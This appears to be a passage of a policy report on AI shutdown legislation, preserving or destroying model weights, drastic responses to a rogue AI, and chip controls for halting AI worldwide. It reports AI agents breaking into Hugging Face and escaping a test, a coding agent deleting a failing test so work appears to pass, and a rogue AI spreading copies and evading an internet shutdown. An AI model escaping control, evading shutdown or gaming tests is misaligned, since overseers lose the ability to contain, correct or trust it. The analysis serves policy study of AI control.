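Critics doubt that officials could act in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The reporting deadline supports his view because a rogue agent could spread before officials learn of it. If its copies doubled every day, one would become four in 48 hours and 32,768 in 15 days. The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning might not be enough for an emergency order.

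Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). This is a good reply to Thierer because a company with a working shutdown procedure could use it within minutes, whether or not an official orders it to. Requiring companies to maintain such a procedure may therefore prevent more harm than giving officials the power to order shutdowns.

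The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cites unauthorised hacks by advanced closed models as a reason to hurry. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". One of the models was also unreleased, and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could remove that doubt by stating that an escape from a test counts as an incident.

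In other respects the triggers are very broad. A programming agent that deletes a failing test to make the program appear to work is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Officials would have to respond proportionately to such a minor fault, but they could use it as a pretext for acting against a company. Thierer worries about that kind of abuse, and about the risk to free speech if the government can switch off a communications technology. Congress dropped a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly because of similar fears.

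The bill guards against abuse through a report to Congress and review in court. These safeguards may come too late, since the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, before any court had ruled on them. California's plan is better in this respect because a developer could seek a quick suspension of the order. But a judge would then have to make a difficult decision within hours about whether a technical danger was real.

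The bill would not cover several kinds of system. Thierer points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill would also not cover a company that published a model's weights but offered no service, or a small company with a dangerous model. Read literally, the revenue test excludes even a large company's new model, because a model released in June earned nothing in the previous calendar year. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government acted.

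The spending threshold will also cover less as training gets cheaper, because a later model could have the same abilities as one covered now but cost too little to fall under the bill. The department must update the definitions annually, which could close some of these gaps. A threshold based on tested abilities would last longer than one based on money, but officials would have to test many more models to apply it.

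Thierer also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, while rivals abroad avoided the expense. The burden of the shutdown procedure itself is probably small, since a company with a closed model already controls the machines that run it. Backup systems and trained staff would cost much more, and hospitals and other users would pay most of that.

### Keeping or destroying the weights

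The FTC's orders make a company destroy its model, whereas the Kill Switch Act would make it preserve the weights of a system that officials have just judged dangerous.

Investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong. Logs record what an agent did, but with the weights researchers can repeat the situation, change one detail at a time and see what makes the model misbehave. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill would preserve records so that people learn from failures. Keeping the weights also allows officials to correct their own mistakes. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier because it still had the model. If the company had deleted the weights on the first night, winning in court would have been of little use.

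But preserving the file also preserves the capability. A thief could steal the file, an employee could leak it, or a later government could decide to use it. Destroying the file removes these risks if no other copy exists.

Whether officials should delete or preserve a model depends on how likely each mistake is and how much damage it would do. Deleting a harmless model wastes the money spent training it. Keeping a model that could help someone start a pandemic might be far worse, even if it were stolen only once. Officials would have to retrain a deleted model to get it back, so it makes sense to preserve models temporarily and delete them later if necessary, as long as the storage is secure.

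A law could require the company to encrypt the weights, keep them on a disconnected machine, and divide the key among itself, a regulator and a court, so that no single party could restart the model. It could also set a date for deleting the weights unless a judge found a reason to keep them. The bill requires preservation but does not specify how securely or for how long.

### An AI system outside anyone's control

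All these laws assume that an identifiable company can obey an order. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, drops that assumption in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He imagines an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and assesses three drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

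One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth, and many data centres might offer similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses might also damage the electricity grid more than the AI, leaving people less able to fight whatever survived.

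Another response is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the main network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of these companies are abroad. It might have more success with the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's root servers are headquartered in the United States. Without the root servers, most name lookups would probably fail within a day as stored copies of the records expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

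Vermeer also considers using other software to fight the rogue AI. Self-copying programs, which he calls digital vermin, could compete with it for computing power, or a "hunter/killer AI" could find and delete its copies. Such software might do less collateral damage and could draw on whole data centres. But a program free enough to outmanoeuvre the rogue AI might itself escape control, while a tightly restricted one might fail to stop it. Nobody has built such a tool for this purpose.

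Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His paper is an exploratory analysis and reports no experiments. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do less damage and could work well against an AI confined to a few known sites. They depend on knowing where the copies are and who can reach the switches, so the records and rehearsals that help with an ordinary shutdown would be useful here too.

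### Removing a capability worldwide

If every commercial AI service shut down, people could still run downloaded models or train new ones. To reverse a capability worldwide, governments would have to prevent both, and keep doing so. Nobody can find every copy of a popular model's weights, so most proposals focus on the chips used to train and run models.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to uranium and proposes that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and use security features that report a chip's location. The main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. The paper doesn't propose removing AI from the world, but a worldwide reversal would need similar controls on everyone.

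Chip controls would restrict training much more than use. A leading training project may need 100,000 chips, while Mozilla's recommended set-up for running Kimi K3 starts at 64. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of 10 million advanced chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a very large training project, but their owners would have to gather them at a site that would be hard to hide. The same chips, scattered in groups of 64, could run about 1,500 copies of Kimi K3. Weaker models need only one chip, so controls might deny most people the strongest abilities of existing models but leave them the rest.

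States would also have to convince one another that they were complying. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't prove that no one has kept a copy of a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues list verifying the decommissioning of old chips among the problems that better technology alone won't solve. An agreement about hardware would be easier to check than one about weights, but a government that doubted its rival's honesty might still keep a secret reserve of chips.

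Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit on hardware. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train now and the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, about 400 chips could train an equivalent model in the same time five years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient methods. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, since a useful idea may come from a small experiment or a page of mathematics. Restricting this research could also hold back medicine and other sciences that use the same methods.

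Enforcement would have to last as long as people could rebuild the capability. Like nuclear disarmament, it would need institutions that outlasted the governments that created them. Inspectors would have to keep up with new chip designs, and some staff would have to continue studying a technology that everyone else had given up.

Proposals differ over who should restrain AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour building the technical, legal and institutional means for an international halt, so that governments could impose one when they agreed it was necessary. This would not require an immediate ban, but rivals would have to accept inspections while still competing.

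Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, others could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This approach needs no world authority, but sabotage would only delay a project, since the country could rebuild it. Only powerful states could make the threat, and a strike on a data centre could start a war. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

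*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter opponents' AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster whatever course AI takes. It would not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. This strategy requires the least cooperation, and much of the work would be useful even if a halt later became possible. But it accepts that advanced AI will exist, and resilience may not be enough against an AI that nobody can control.

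| Approach | What it could achieve | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Stops large training projects and restricts the use of the largest models | Intrusive inspections, lost benefits and a powerful enforcement body |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Delays one country's bid for dominance | War through error or escalation |
| Resilience | Limits the damage from AI | Leaves the capability in place |

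A halt could also concentrate power if the enforcing governments exempted their own laboratories and kept the strongest AI while everyone else gave it up. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole control of a vastly superior AI could dominate its rivals, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Barnett and Scher count permanent authoritarian rule among the catastrophes they want to prevent. Having several rival states share control of the inspectors, and allowing no exemptions, would reduce this risk.

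An expiry date would protect people further, since the enforcement body would lose its powers unless governments renewed them. But a country that wanted to resume training could refuse to renew them, and the chips, published methods and hidden copies of models would still exist.
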